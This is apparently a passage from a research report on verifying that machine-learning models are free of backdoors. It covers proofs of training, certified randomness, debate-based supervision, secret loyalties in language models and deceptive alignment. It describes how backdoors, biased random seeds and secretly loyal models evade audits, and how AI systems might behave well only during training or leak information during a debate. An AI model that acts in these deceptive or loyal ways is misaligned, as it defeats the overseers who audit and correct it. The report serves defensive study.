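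The same reasoning shows that some models cannot be repaired efficiently. If an efficient mitigator could recover the original answers of the obfuscated pseudorandom function built by Christiano and colleagues, comparing them with the delivered function's answers would reveal the trigger. Their theorem rules this out under its assumptions, so no such mitigator exists for general circuits, and any successful one has to exploit some structure in the task.

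### Large language models

A defender could check a language model's addition in the same way as the faulty calculator's, by splitting the numbers at random and asking the model to add the pieces. Nobody knows a comparable trick for most uses of these models. To self-correct a model's summary of a contract, a defender would need to turn the request into several random requests, each typical of ordinary use, whose answers together determine the right summary. Vafa lists it as an open question whether natural language has this property in any meaningful sense.

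The other requirements are just as hard to meet. The proofs assume that inputs come from a known distribution, usually uniform over a simple region, but nobody can write down the distribution of prompts. They also assume that labels are close to a simple mathematical function, but a prompt usually has many acceptable answers, and there is no agreed way to average them.

A rough counterpart to smoothing for text is to paraphrase the prompt several times and look for an answer that most versions produce. This would probably defeat a trigger hidden in deliberate typos. It wouldn't help against a trigger that depends on meaning, such as the software engineer's biography in the tests by Keenan and colleagues, because any faithful paraphrase keeps that information. Such a trigger is comparable to one that is too large for the noise used in smoothing.

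The separation between mitigation and detection is somewhat encouraging because it means that, for generative tasks, an attack that provably nobody can detect may still be possible to neutralise. Gluch and Goldwasser connect this separation with the trend towards using more computation when a model answers, and cite experiments by Zaremba and colleagues (2025) in which longer reasoning made models more robust to many kinds of attack. But if the model itself is suspect, its extra reasoning comes from the same weights as any backdoor. The mitigator in the proof succeeds because it adds trustworthy data that the attacker hasn't seen, and a company that has only downloaded a model has no obvious equivalent.

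## Checking how a model was trained

The bank could also ask Snoogle to prove that it ran the agreed training procedure on the agreed data. A valid proof would rule out the signature verifier and the check hidden in an obfuscated network, because the agreed procedure adds neither. It would also rule out backdoors that nobody has invented yet, if planting them requires departing from the procedure.

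The bank could get the same assurance by repeating the whole training run and comparing the weights, but if it had that much computing power, it would have little need for Snoogle. With a *proof of training*, the bank only has to run a short check. A *zero-knowledge* version also keeps the data and the weights secret from whoever runs the check. The bank already has both, so secrecy matters more when the checker is an outsider, such as a regulator. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) traces the idea to Garg and colleagues, who published the first practical version in 2023.

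### How the proof works

1. The bank and Snoogle write down the exact procedure, including the architecture, the learning rate, the number of steps and the rule for choosing each step's examples.
2. Snoogle publishes commitments to the data and the starting weights. A commitment is a short fingerprint that stops Snoogle from changing them later.
3. At each training step, Snoogle computes the gradient and the new weights, commits to the new weights, and proves that they follow from the old ones.
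4. Snoogle combines the proofs for all the steps into one.
5. The bank checks the combined proof and confirms that the last commitment matches the weights it received.

Snoogle can commit to the data by hashing every application, then hashing the results in pairs until one hash remains. The bank supplied the data, so it can compute the same hash and check that the two match. If the data has a million applications, Snoogle can show that a batch contains a particular one by revealing about 20 hashes.

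Most of the work in a training step is matrix multiplication, and each entry of a matrix product is a sum of many products. The *sumcheck protocol* proves such a sum without making the bank add it up. Suppose Snoogle claims, working modulo 101, that the inner product of $(3,1,4,2)$ and $(2,5,1,3)$ is 21. Label the four positions 00, 01, 10 and 11. The lists then become functions of two variables,

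$$a(x,y)=3+x-2y,\qquad b(x,y)=2-x+3y-xy,$$

which give the listed values when $x$ and $y$ are 0 or 1. Snoogle sends the polynomial

$$g(x)=a(x,0)\,b(x,0)+a(x,1)\,b(x,1)=11+2x-3x^2 .$$

The bank checks that $g(0)+g(1)=11+10=21$. It then picks a random number, say 4, and asks Snoogle to prove that $a(4,0)b(4,0)+a(4,1)b(4,1)$ equals $g(4)$, which is 72 modulo 101. This sum has two terms instead of four.

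If the true total weren't 21, Snoogle would have to send a wrong polynomial to pass the first check. Two different quadratics agree at no more than two points, so the new claim would also be false unless the bank picked one of those points, which has a probability of at most 2/101. Real systems use around $2^{254}$ numbers instead of 101, so cheating practically never works. Each round halves the number of terms, so a million terms take 20 rounds. The last claim is about the values of $a$ and $b$ at one random point, and Snoogle proves it from its commitments.

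Functions such as softmax don't reduce to sums and products, so both sides use a public table of inputs and outputs, and Snoogle proves that every pair it used is in the table. The bank doesn't have to take part in the rounds, because Snoogle can compute each challenge by hashing all its earlier messages.

These proofs rely on hardness assumptions of their own. *zkLoRA* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses commitments that are safe only if discrete logarithms on a certain elliptic curve are hard to compute. Someone who could compute them could commit to one set of weights and later pass off another as the original. Commitments built from hashes don't rely on elliptic curves.

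The software can also fail to prove what it should in theory. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026) report in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* that their modified version of one prover, which certifies a language model's outputs, still produced a passing proof after someone changed the weights, because the code didn't tie the weights to the claim.

### Why the random numbers matter

A proof of training shows that the final weights follow from the data, the procedure and the random numbers. Snoogle could therefore give a valid proof for the cosine backdoor, which requires tampering only with the random numbers.

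Published protocols can have this gap. zkLoRA, for example, takes "randomly initialized" matrices as input, samples a batch, and proves the calculations that follow. *Founding Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training on Optimum Vicinity* (Tan, Gascón and colleagues, 2025) points out that a trainer who picks the random seed can bias the model even when running the algorithm correctly.

The bank could require that a public generator produce all the random numbers from one short seed. Snoogle then couldn't choose the first-layer weights one by one, or find a seed that produces Gaussian pancakes in any realistic number of attempts. But it could still train with many seeds and keep the model it liked best, since every one of those models would have a valid proof. If one honest run in ten produces a model that approves a certain borderline applicant, Snoogle has a 90% chance of getting at least one such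 model in 22 runs.

### Three ways to certify the randomness

Goldwasser and colleagues suggest three remedies. The simplest is for the bank to supply the random numbers. It should send them only after Snoogle has committed to any data or settings it controls, because otherwise Snoogle could adapt those to the numbers. *Proof-of-Learning with Incentive Security* (2024) similarly uses a seed that the trainer can't predict, so that nobody can hand in a model prepared earlier.

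Different types of graphics processor (GPU) can produce different random numbers from the same seed. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (2024), in which an auditor repeats the training, found that five types of GPU produced the same numbers from one seed only in blocks of up to 40,960. It therefore builds longer lists from such blocks.

This remedy protects the bank but not necessarily anyone else. If a regulator also relies on the classifier, a dishonest bank could supply first-layer weights drawn from the Gaussian pancakes distribution and keep the backdoor key.

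The second remedy is for Snoogle to prove that it sampled the numbers properly. The proof has to cover how it produced them, because pancakes pass every efficient test of the numbers themselves. For example, Snoogle could produce them by hashing a public value that didn't exist when it made its commitments and that it couldn't influence. If it could influence the value, it could try many versions, as with seeds.

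In the third remedy, several servers generate the numbers with a coin-flipping protocol, an idea that Manuel Blum published in 1981. Each server picks a random string and publishes a commitment to it. Once all the commitments are published, the servers reveal their strings and add them bit by bit modulo 2. For example, the strings 0110, 1011 and 0001 give 1100. If even one server picks its string at random, the result is random, because the others committed to theirs without knowing it. A dishonest server can still wait to see the other strings, work out the result and refuse to reveal its own. The protocol needs a rule for that case other than starting again, which would let the server reject unfavorable results.

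Certified randomness would also stop Snoogle from planting the sign-vector backdoor of Bogdanov and colleagues. Even a clean first layer almost always contains vectors that would work as keys, but Snoogle couldn't efficiently find one in a matrix it didn't choose.

Tan and colleagues avoid the problem for models whose training is a convex optimisation problem, such as logistic regression. The best weights then depend only on the data, so the trainer proves that the delivered weights are close to the best ones, regardless of how it found them. This wouldn't expose the cosine backdoor, which is in the first layer. Fitting the output layer can be a convex problem, but only once the first layer is fixed.

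### What a proof costs

Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026) compiled the resource requirements of earlier systems in *zkLLMPoT*. These systems include Kaizen, from *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks* (2024), which produces a proof at the end of each training step. The table also includes zkLoRA and Liang and colleagues' own system.

| System | What it proves | Model | Proving time | Checking time |
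|---|---|---|---|---|
| Garg and colleagues | Training | Logistic regression, about 1,000 parameters | 600 s, plus 3,690 s for commitments | 30 s |
| ZKAudit | One training step | Image classifier, 3.5 million | 328 s | 0.006 s |
| Kaizen | One training step | Image classifier, 10.1 million | 882 s, plus 218 s for commitments | 0.13 s |
| zkLoRA | One fine-tuning step on one example | Language models, 3–13 billion | 122–249 s, plus 156–554 s for commitments | 2–4 s |
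| zkLLMPoT | A test score, not training | Language models, 1.1–1.5 billion | 41–59 s, plus 138–206 s for commitments | Under 0.5 s |

At Kaizen's speed, proving 10,000 training steps would take 102 days, not counting the commitments. Other systems are faster. *Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) cites one that takes less than a second per step for a model with 10 million parameters.

zkLoRA handles much larger models because it proves only low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a kind of fine-tuning that leaves the original weights alone and trains small added matrices. When Xia and colleagues tested it on a 7-billion-parameter model, proving one step took 38 seconds for an input of 64 tokens and 253 seconds for 2,048. If the cost grows in proportion to the number of examples, proving 1,000 steps with 16 long examples each would take 47 days on one GPU. Checking was also slower than Liao and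 colleagues had reported, at 12 to 40 seconds per step.

Xia and colleagues calculate that proving a step takes 5,000 to 11,100 times as long as running it. Since the proof took 253 seconds, the higher ratio implies that the ordinary step took 0.023 seconds, which seems too fast for the whole model on that hardware. If they timed only part of the ordinary step, the overhead is probably closer to the factor of a thousand that they give elsewhere. If the proof also covered only part of the model, a full proof would take longer than 253 seconds.

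Proofs about smaller models may be more useful to a bank. *ZKBoost* (Melissaris, Polychroniadou and colleagues, 2026) gives the first proof of training for XGBoost, a popular method that combines many decision trees and works well on tables of data such as loan records.

Liang and colleagues consider it impractical to prove every step of training a large language model, so zkLLMPoT proves a test result instead. The trainer commits to the weights, an auditor then chooses some text, and the trainer proves how well the model predicts it. Because the weights are fixed first, the trainer can't tune the model to a known test. But a model with an undetectable backdoor would still pass, as it would any accuracy test. Liang and colleagues warn against reading the certificate as a guarantee of safety or provenance. The times they report are sums of separate measurements for the main operations.

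No one has produced a cryptographic proof of a complete training run of a frontier language model. *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, 2026) cites an estimate that existing methods would multiply the cost of a run by about 500,000, from \$100 million to \$50 trillion, for example.

### Checking only some of the steps

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues propose a design with less overhead. The trainer commits to the data, architecture and starting weights, then publishes hashes of intermediate results during training. Devices on the network independently record the traffic between machines. An auditor later picks steps at random, and the trainer reruns them and proves that the results match the hashes. The design would check the floating-point arithmetic that GPUs perform, whereas the systems in the previous section first convert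 the model to whole-number arithmetic. The team estimates an overhead of 2–10% for the trainer, mostly from making GPUs give exactly repeatable results, and thinks a proof of concept would take about three years.

Liu and Sharma have built a system that records every update and replays a random sample. In tests on language models with up to 2 billion parameters, it slowed training by a factor of at most 1.19. Its practical version works only if the trainer can't break into an obfuscated program running on the trainer's own machine.

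Sampling is far better at catching widespread cheating than at catching a single bad step. Suppose an auditor checks 10,000 of a million training steps, chosen at random. A trainer who cheats in 1,000 steps has about a 1 in 23,000 chance of escaping, but one who cheats in a single step has a 99% chance. One step could be enough to plant a backdoor, because the trainer could use it to replace all the weights with ones prepared in advance. To have a 99% chance of catching that, the auditor would have to check 99% of the steps or find some other way to notice the sudden change.

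Special hardware could be much faster. A *trusted execution environment*, a protected part of a chip, certifies which program it ran, but the bank has to trust the chip's maker. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposes rerunning a sample of the work on isolated machines, with zero-knowledge proofs as a tentative "plan B".

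### What a valid proof doesn't cover

A commitment shows which data Snoogle used, but not whether the data were clean. If someone has poisoned the data, honest training will install the backdoor and the proof will still be valid. The method in *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (Akgül, Borg and colleagues, 2025) therefore also records where the data came from and how much of each source the trainer used. ZKAudit lets an auditor ask questions about the committed data, such as how many records contain a certain phrase, but the auditor has to know what to ask.

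Verified training with certified randomness would still make a poisoner's job harder, because the secret could enter only through the data. By Kaneko's theorem, labels alone can't hide it from a defender with enough correctly labelled examples. The bank would have the poisoned examples but would first have to pick them out from the ordinary ones.

Fine-tuning proofs have a similar gap because they don't check the original model. If a 13-billion-parameter model already contains a backdoor, zkLoRA can still prove that it was fine-tuned correctly, but the proof won't reveal the backdoor.

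The bank may also need Snoogle to design the training procedure. Goldwasser and colleagues consider this case much harder and leave it open. Snoogle could propose an architecture that includes a signature verifier, describe it as an error-checking layer, and then prove that it followed its own design. *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) notes that proofs of training usually make the procedure public, so the bank could at least have an expert read it. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues' design keeps the architecture secret, which protects the trainer's business but prevents such a review.

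Finally, honest training can produce harmful behaviour that nobody planned. The proof would be just as valid if the agreed procedure produced a classifier that is vulnerable to ordinary adversarial examples, a classifier that has learned to associate cows with grass, or an AI system that has learned to behave well only during training.

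## What a claim that a model is clean is worth when no one can refute it

Without a proof of training, the bank has only Snoogle's word that the classifier is clean. Snoogle can safely call a backdoored classifier clean if nobody can show otherwise. An honest seller would make the same claim and usually couldn't prove it.

### Refuting the claim and proving it

A false claim that a model is clean can have a short refutation. For a cosine network, the refutation is the backdoor key, whose inner products with the weight vectors are all close to half-integers. For an obfuscated network, a single triggered input is enough. Anyone can check either one quickly, but finding one without Snoogle's help may be infeasible.

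Proving that a model is clean means showing that no backdoor key exists, and there are far too many possible keys to try them all. Some claims of this kind do have short proofs, such as the claim that a number is prime, even though it covers every possible divisor.

A clean cosine network can also have a short proof that it has no key of the usual kind. Suppose it has one input and three features, with weights 0.7, 0.4 and 1.1. Since $0.7+0.4-1.1=0$, multiplying the weights by any key gives three products for which the first plus the second minus the third is zero. If all three products were half-integers, that total would be a half-integer too, so no key can work. In a wide clean network with an odd number of features, some choice of plus and minus signs almost always makes the weight vectors nearly cancel, which rules out every key up to a certain length. But anyone who could find those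 signs efficiently could also solve CLWE, the problem whose hardness hides the backdoor. The proof would also rule out only this kind of backdoor.

For the sign-vector networks of Bogdanov and colleagues, no one can prove from the weights that a network is clean, even with unlimited time. If the total variation distance between the clean and backdoored distributions is 0.01 and 99% of clean networks had such a proof, at least 98% of backdoored networks would have one too. Honestly trained networks contain the same hidden collisions, so "clean" describes what the trainer knows rather than the weights. Two sellers could deliver identical files even if one drew the first layer honestly and the other built it around a vector and kept that vector.

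The dishonest seller could prove that it knows such a vector by revealing it, but the honest seller has no comparable way to prove that it doesn't know one. At most, it can show that it had no chance to plant one, because the random numbers came from a source it didn't control.

### What passing a test is worth

Bayes' rule gives the value of a passed test:

$$\frac{\Pr[\text{backdoored}\mid\text{pass}]}{\Pr[\text{clean}\mid\text{pass}]}=\frac{\Pr[\text{backdoored}]}{\Pr[\text{clean}]}\times\frac{\Pr[\text{pass}\mid\text{backdoored}]}{\Pr[\text{pass}\mid\text{clean}]} .$$

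Suppose the bank thinks there is a 1% chance that Snoogle planted a backdoor, which is odds of 1 to 99. If backdoored models pass nearly as often as clean ones, the last fraction is nearly 1 and the odds barely change. The table shows the effect of passing each of four tests. The scanner's rates are those *Trigger in the Haystack* reports for models with fixed malicious responses, and the other rates are illustrative.

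| Test | Clean models that pass | Backdoored models that pass | Chance of a backdoor after a pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scanner for ordinary poisoned language models | 100% | 12% | 0.12% |
| Detector with an advantage of 0.12 | 56% | 44% | 0.79% |
| Best possible test at a total variation distance of 0.01 | 50.5% | 49.5% | 0.98% |
| Efficient test with an advantage of $2^{-40}$ | 50% | 50%, less $2^{-40}$ | 1%, less about $2\times10^{-14}$ |

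Passing a test with a tiny advantage could still be convincing evidence if the test passed almost no models. For a pass to halve the odds that a model is backdoored, backdoored models must pass at most half as often as clean ones, so the advantage must be at least half the rate at which clean models pass. With an advantage of $2^{-40}$, such a test would pass at most about one clean model in 550 billion.

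Hiring more auditors doesn't solve this problem, because a hundred efficient tests run one after another amount to a single efficient test, which the undetectability theorems cover.

The bank's 1% probably includes several kinds of backdoor. If 0.9 percentage points are for ordinary poisoning and 0.1 for a cryptographic backdoor, passing the scanner in the table cuts the total to about 0.21%. Nearly half of that is for the cryptographic kind, which further scanning can't reduce.

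The bank may learn more from waiting than from testing. Suppose half of all sellers who plant a backdoor are exposed within two years, because a customer or an employee leaks a triggered input. Two years without a leak would then cut the chance of a backdoor from 1% to about 0.5%. The estimate depends on how many people know about the backdoor and how well they keep secrets, which the bank can't learn from cryptography.

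### A judge who waits for a refutation

Some proposals for supervising advanced AI depend on false claims being refuted. In *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018), two AI systems, Alice and Bob, answer a question and then take turns making short statements to a human judge, who picks the winner. If Alice recommends a holiday in Bali, Bob can point out that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time, and Alice can reply that an expedited service is available. The judge follows one line of argument instead of every possible one. The proposal depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie."

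Irving and colleagues proved that, with perfect play, debate lets a judge limited to polynomial time settle any question in PSPACE, the class of problems solvable with polynomial memory. A judge who only checks a single debater's answer can settle only questions in NP. The claim that a classifier has no trigger would be an easy case for debate, because if Alice is lying, Bob names a trigger and the judge tries it.

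However, the theorem assumes the debaters have unlimited computing power. If Alice and Bob are efficient and neither has the key, Bob can't find the trigger, and Alice wins with a false claim.

Irving and colleagues devised a game in which a debater's silence can be good evidence. Two debaters, Alice and Bob, see a photograph of a cat or a dog, and each may reveal one pixel to the judge. If Alice lies about a pixel's colour, Bob can win by revealing that pixel, so the judge can treat his failure to do so as an admission that she is right. This works because Bob can see the picture. If they were debating whether a model had an undetectable backdoor, Bob would have nothing to reveal whether or not Alice was lying, so the judge would learn almost nothing from his silence.

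*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) describes the 2018 approach as treating failure to refute an argument as potentially reliable proof of it. Beth Barnes reported in 2020 that this can go wrong in practice, because a debater can break a false claim into so many difficult parts that nobody can find the false one. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the problem with a number that is the product of two large primes. Alice says the number is prime, divides the possible factors into intervals, and claims that each one contains no factor. Bob knows from a fast test that the number isn't prime, but he can't find a factor, so he doesn't know which interval to challenge. With an undetectable backdoor, Bob wouldn't even know that Alice is wrong.

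Irving and colleagues propose training the debaters by self-play, so Bob could be a copy of Alice. If Alice had planted the backdoor and remembered the key, Bob would know it too and could win by revealing it. This doesn't help if only Snoogle has the key.

### Three rules for the judge

Suppose a judge hears debates about 10,000 classifiers, of which 100 have undetectable backdoors, and no debater knows any of the keys.

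A judge who accepts every unrefuted claim accepts all 10,000, including the 100 backdoored ones. This may still be reasonable, since the bank comes out ahead on average if a clean classifier earns it \$1 million and a backdoored one costs it less than \$99 million. But the bank could work that out from its initial 1% estimate without holding any debates.

A judge who demands proof rejects all 10,000 models, including the 9,900 clean ones, unless the sellers can prove how they trained them. This protects the bank from Snoogle but also turns away every honest seller who can't afford such a proof.

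The judge could instead accept only narrower claims, for example that no edit below a certain size can move a smoothed score by more than a quarter. Such a claim can be true of all 10,000 classifiers, whatever their sellers planted. But the bank may treat it as if it meant "clean", or forget the conditions it depends on.

Irving and colleagues also want judges to reward a debater who admits ignorance and can show that it is justified. Here the debater could cite an undetectability theorem if one covers the procedure that trained the classifier. For most networks no such theorem exists, so the debater would find it harder to show that nobody can know. Irving and colleagues warn that debate becomes useless if the winning strategy is always to plead ignorance.

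### What newer debate protocols assume

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) removed the need for unlimited computing power. In its protocol, the honest debater needs only polynomially many steps, even against an opponent who uses exponentially many. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) restates a version for procedures that involve chance. Alice works through the procedure step by step, reporting the probability of each outcome. Bob can object to any step, and the judge checks only that one. If Bob never objects, the judge accepts Alice's result, and his silence is good evidence here because he can check every step himself.

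This protocol might settle whether Snoogle trained the model as agreed, but it can't settle whether the model has an undetectable backdoor, because no efficient procedure can. A second company would repeat the training run and point to the first step where its result differed, and the bank would rerun only that step. Both companies would contribute to every random number, as in coin flipping between servers, which would also stop Snoogle from planting Gaussian pancakes. But the bank would have to pay for the second run and trust the two companies not to collude.

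In prover-estimator debate, the 2025 protocol, Alice still splits her claim into subclaims, but Bob only has to give each one a probability. Alice then has to say which probability is wrong, and whether it is too high or too low. If one of 100 subclaims is false and neither debater knows which, Bob can give each a 99% chance of being true. Alice can't reliably find a serious error in those probabilities, so her obfuscated argument gains her very little.

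But the protocol also rejects some true claims. Its theorem covers questions that have a checkable proof whether the answer is yes or no, but when the question is whether a model is clean, there is generally a checkable proof only if the answer is no. Alice's argument must also be *stable*, meaning that small errors in the probabilities of the subclaims change the conclusion only to a limited extent. (Brown-Cohen and colleagues corrected the definition after finding an error in an earlier version.) If two thirds of studies find that a drug works, "most studies find that it works" is fairly stable, because a few bad studies wouldn't change it.

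The claim "No input is a trigger" is very unstable, because one exception makes it false. Suppose Alice argues for it by repeatedly halving the set of 128-bit inputs. An error can double at each of the 128 levels. By the theorem's formula, an honest Alice's guaranteed reward would be only $2^{-129}$, far too small to train on. So this protocol would protect the bank from Snoogle's false claim but wouldn't help an honest seller establish a true one.

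*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) identifies obfuscated arguments as the main way its debate protocol could fail, and suggests that prover-estimator debate may avoid them. Holland and colleagues describe another problem, which remains even when the verdict is correct. A debater often has many ways to win and can choose among them to pass on information unrelated to the question. They show that the amount of information can grow in proportion to the number of rounds. A debater that knew a backdoor key might therefore leak the key during a debate it deserved to win.

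### Narrower claims that evidence can support

The bank can establish several useful things without knowing whether the classifier is clean.

| Claim | What it needs |
|---|---|
| The classifier is wrong on at most 0.1% of ordinary applications | About 3,000 fresh, random, correctly labelled applications with no mistakes, for 95% confidence |
| No edit below a stated size moves the score by more than a stated amount | Bounded scores, and a bank that averages them over noisy copies; the noise must leave the classifier accurate enough to use |
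| This application is not a trigger | A random trigger, a backdoor that changes very few results, and an original classifier from a class simple enough to relearn |
| The repaired answer doesn't depend on what the seller planted | An accurate classifier, a known distribution of inputs, and true answers with a suitable structure, such as a nearly linear formula |
| The seller followed the agreed training procedure | A valid proof of training with certified random numbers; the data and the procedure itself need separate checks |
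| The model probably has no backdoor of a particular known kind | A scanner with measured error rates on similar models, and an attacker who hasn't designed the backdoor to evade it |

Of the claims here, only the one about edits covers triggers chosen by an attacker without assumptions about the true answers or the training, and it covers them only up to the stated size.

### Verifying that a model has no hidden loyalty

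A related question is whether a language model secretly serves someone. Forethought's *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* defines a secret loyalty as an undisclosed orientation that someone has intentionally given a model to advance a particular actor's interests. That actor, the principal, might be a government or a company executive. Some secret loyalties resemble ordinary backdoors, with a fixed trigger and a fixed action. At the other extreme, the model decides when to act and what to do.

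Because the definition of a secret loyalty depends on intent, behaviour alone can't always show whether a model has one. A position paper by Kwon and colleagues, *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, cites a deployed model that consulted one person's views before answering some politically sensitive questions. According to a LessWrong post, *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties*, the developer, xAI, said that this was unintended and came from the model's knowledge of who had made it. The same behaviour would be a secret loyalty if someone had trained the model to do it and not disclosed it.

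In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) trained language models of 1.5, 7 and 32 billion parameters to favour one politician. When a user held extreme views that would benefit this politician if acted on, the models encouraged the user to act, even violently. Otherwise they behaved normally. The loyalty appeared in about 70% of test conversations designed to activate it, and in at most 1% of similar conversations about other politicians.

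They then ran five kinds of black-box test, with 30 answers per test for each model and level of auditor knowledge. Auditors who didn't know the politician's name detected nothing in any model, even if they knew what activated the loyalty. The tests also detected nothing in the original models. By Bayes' rule, if an auditor thinks there is a 1% chance that a model has a hidden loyalty, a test that every model passes leaves that chance at 1%. When the auditors knew the name, the best detection rate was 17%.

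An automated auditor that was given both the name and the activating condition did better, but its results were hard to interpret. It triggered the behaviour in 40–50% of conversations with the three main models, but the original 1.5-billion-parameter model also gave loyal-looking answers in 70%. An auditor therefore needs to compare a suspect model with models that weren't trained to show the behaviour, or it may mistake a clean model for a backdoored one.

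These loyalties aren't cryptographic, and Lamerton and Roger suggest that tests with access to the weights may find them. An auditor could also try every plausible combination of principal and activating condition. Testing 1,000 principals under 100 conditions, with 20 conversations for each pair, would take two million conversations. Lamerton and Roger consider such a broad search impractical, but it would be far smaller than the search needed to guess a cryptographic key. A company could test a shorter list and claim only that it found no loyalty to anyone on the list under the listed conditions.

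Looking at the training data worked better than questioning the models. Lamerton and Roger had another language model rate how suspicious 100 random training conversations looked. When 12.5% of the data was poisoned, five of the seven conversations with the highest rating were poisoned. When 3.125% was poisoned, one of the three with the highest rating was. These samples are small, and Lamerton and Roger warn that an attacker might hide a loyalty in innocent-looking data.

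*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) provides a set of 56 language models that have hidden behaviours, including secret geopolitical loyalties, and don't disclose them when asked. Auditors can use these models to measure how often a test misses a planted behaviour, which is one of the numbers needed to apply Bayes' rule. That rate may be different for a loyalty planted by someone with more skill or a different method.

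The value of a clean report also depends on who does the audit. The Foundation for American Innovation argues that US government agencies have good reason to look for loyalties to AI companies or foreign states, but that the executive branch has no incentive to look for loyalties to itself. If an agency would report "nothing found" whether or not a model was loyal to the executive branch, its report is no evidence on that question. The think tank's *Secret Loyalties in Government AI* adds that a company whose government business depends on the evaluation has an incentive to build what the evaluator prefers.

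### AI systems that behave well only in training

A hidden goal could also arise without anyone planting it. In *deceptive alignment*, an AI system works out what its training rewards and does that, but behaves differently when it sees signs that training is over. ARC compares such a system to a backdoored model, with the training process as the attacker, a sign that training is over as the trigger, and a system that cooperates everywhere as the clean model.

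Good behaviour in training is weak evidence because both systems would show it. The comparison also suggests that the misbehaviour must be rare on training inputs. If it appeared on one input in a million, a billion training examples would contain about a thousand cases, and training would probably correct it. At one in a trillion, it would probably never appear in training. ARC uses this kind of argument to conclude that the two systems would differ rarely enough for a defender with unlimited computing power to win its detection game.

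But that defender relies on the trigger being random. In deceptive alignment, the trigger depends on the system's reasoning about its situation, and relearning could reproduce that reasoning. ARC worries that other ways of favouring simple or general solutions might favour deception too, because reasoning about goals is a general strategy.

ARC thinks ordinary training is very unlikely to produce anything as precise as an obfuscated pseudorandom function, so the proof that some backdoored circuits are undetectable is little evidence about whether deceptive systems can be detected. But trained networks are hard to understand, and a deceptive system might be hard to detect for that reason alone.

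Unlike the bank, the developer can also examine the training data and watch the model change during training. In a 2024 talk, ARC's Jacob Hilton suggested looking for the moment when the unwanted behaviour first appears. This is harder if no training input triggers the behaviour, because the developer would have to recognise it from the model's internals.

The trigger in deceptive alignment may also be much easier to come across than a digital signature. If real use contains the signs the system responds to, users could set off the trigger without trying. The claim that the system is safe might then be refuted soon after release, possibly by the harm the developer was trying to prevent.

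### How decisive the negative results are

Goldwasser and colleagues call their theorems "decisive negative results" for current ways of holding outside trainers accountable, and conclude that anyone who uses an untrusted party's classifier must assume the risk of a backdoor. That seems right for a customer who can only query the model, because a seller can add a signature backdoor to any classifier whose inputs have room for a signature.

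The objection that the proofs cover only special cases is stronger for someone who has the weights. The proofs apply to networks with a fixed random first layer, obfuscated networks, and trained classifiers under the noise model of Choudhary and colleagues. None of them shows that an ordinary network can hide a backdoor from someone who compares it with ordinary training runs. But if the hardness assumptions hold, the proofs do rule out a general method for certifying every network from its weights, because one class of counterexamples is enough to rule it out.

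Christiano and colleagues have some hope that mechanistic defences might spot the part of a deceptive system that recognises training, because that part would be active on a trigger but inactive on most random inputs. Their theorem rules out an efficient defence for all polynomial-size circuits, so a successful one would have to exploit a property particular to trained networks. They acknowledge that they have few examples, and nobody has found a sign of a backdoor in neural networks as simple as the depth of a leaf in a decision tree.
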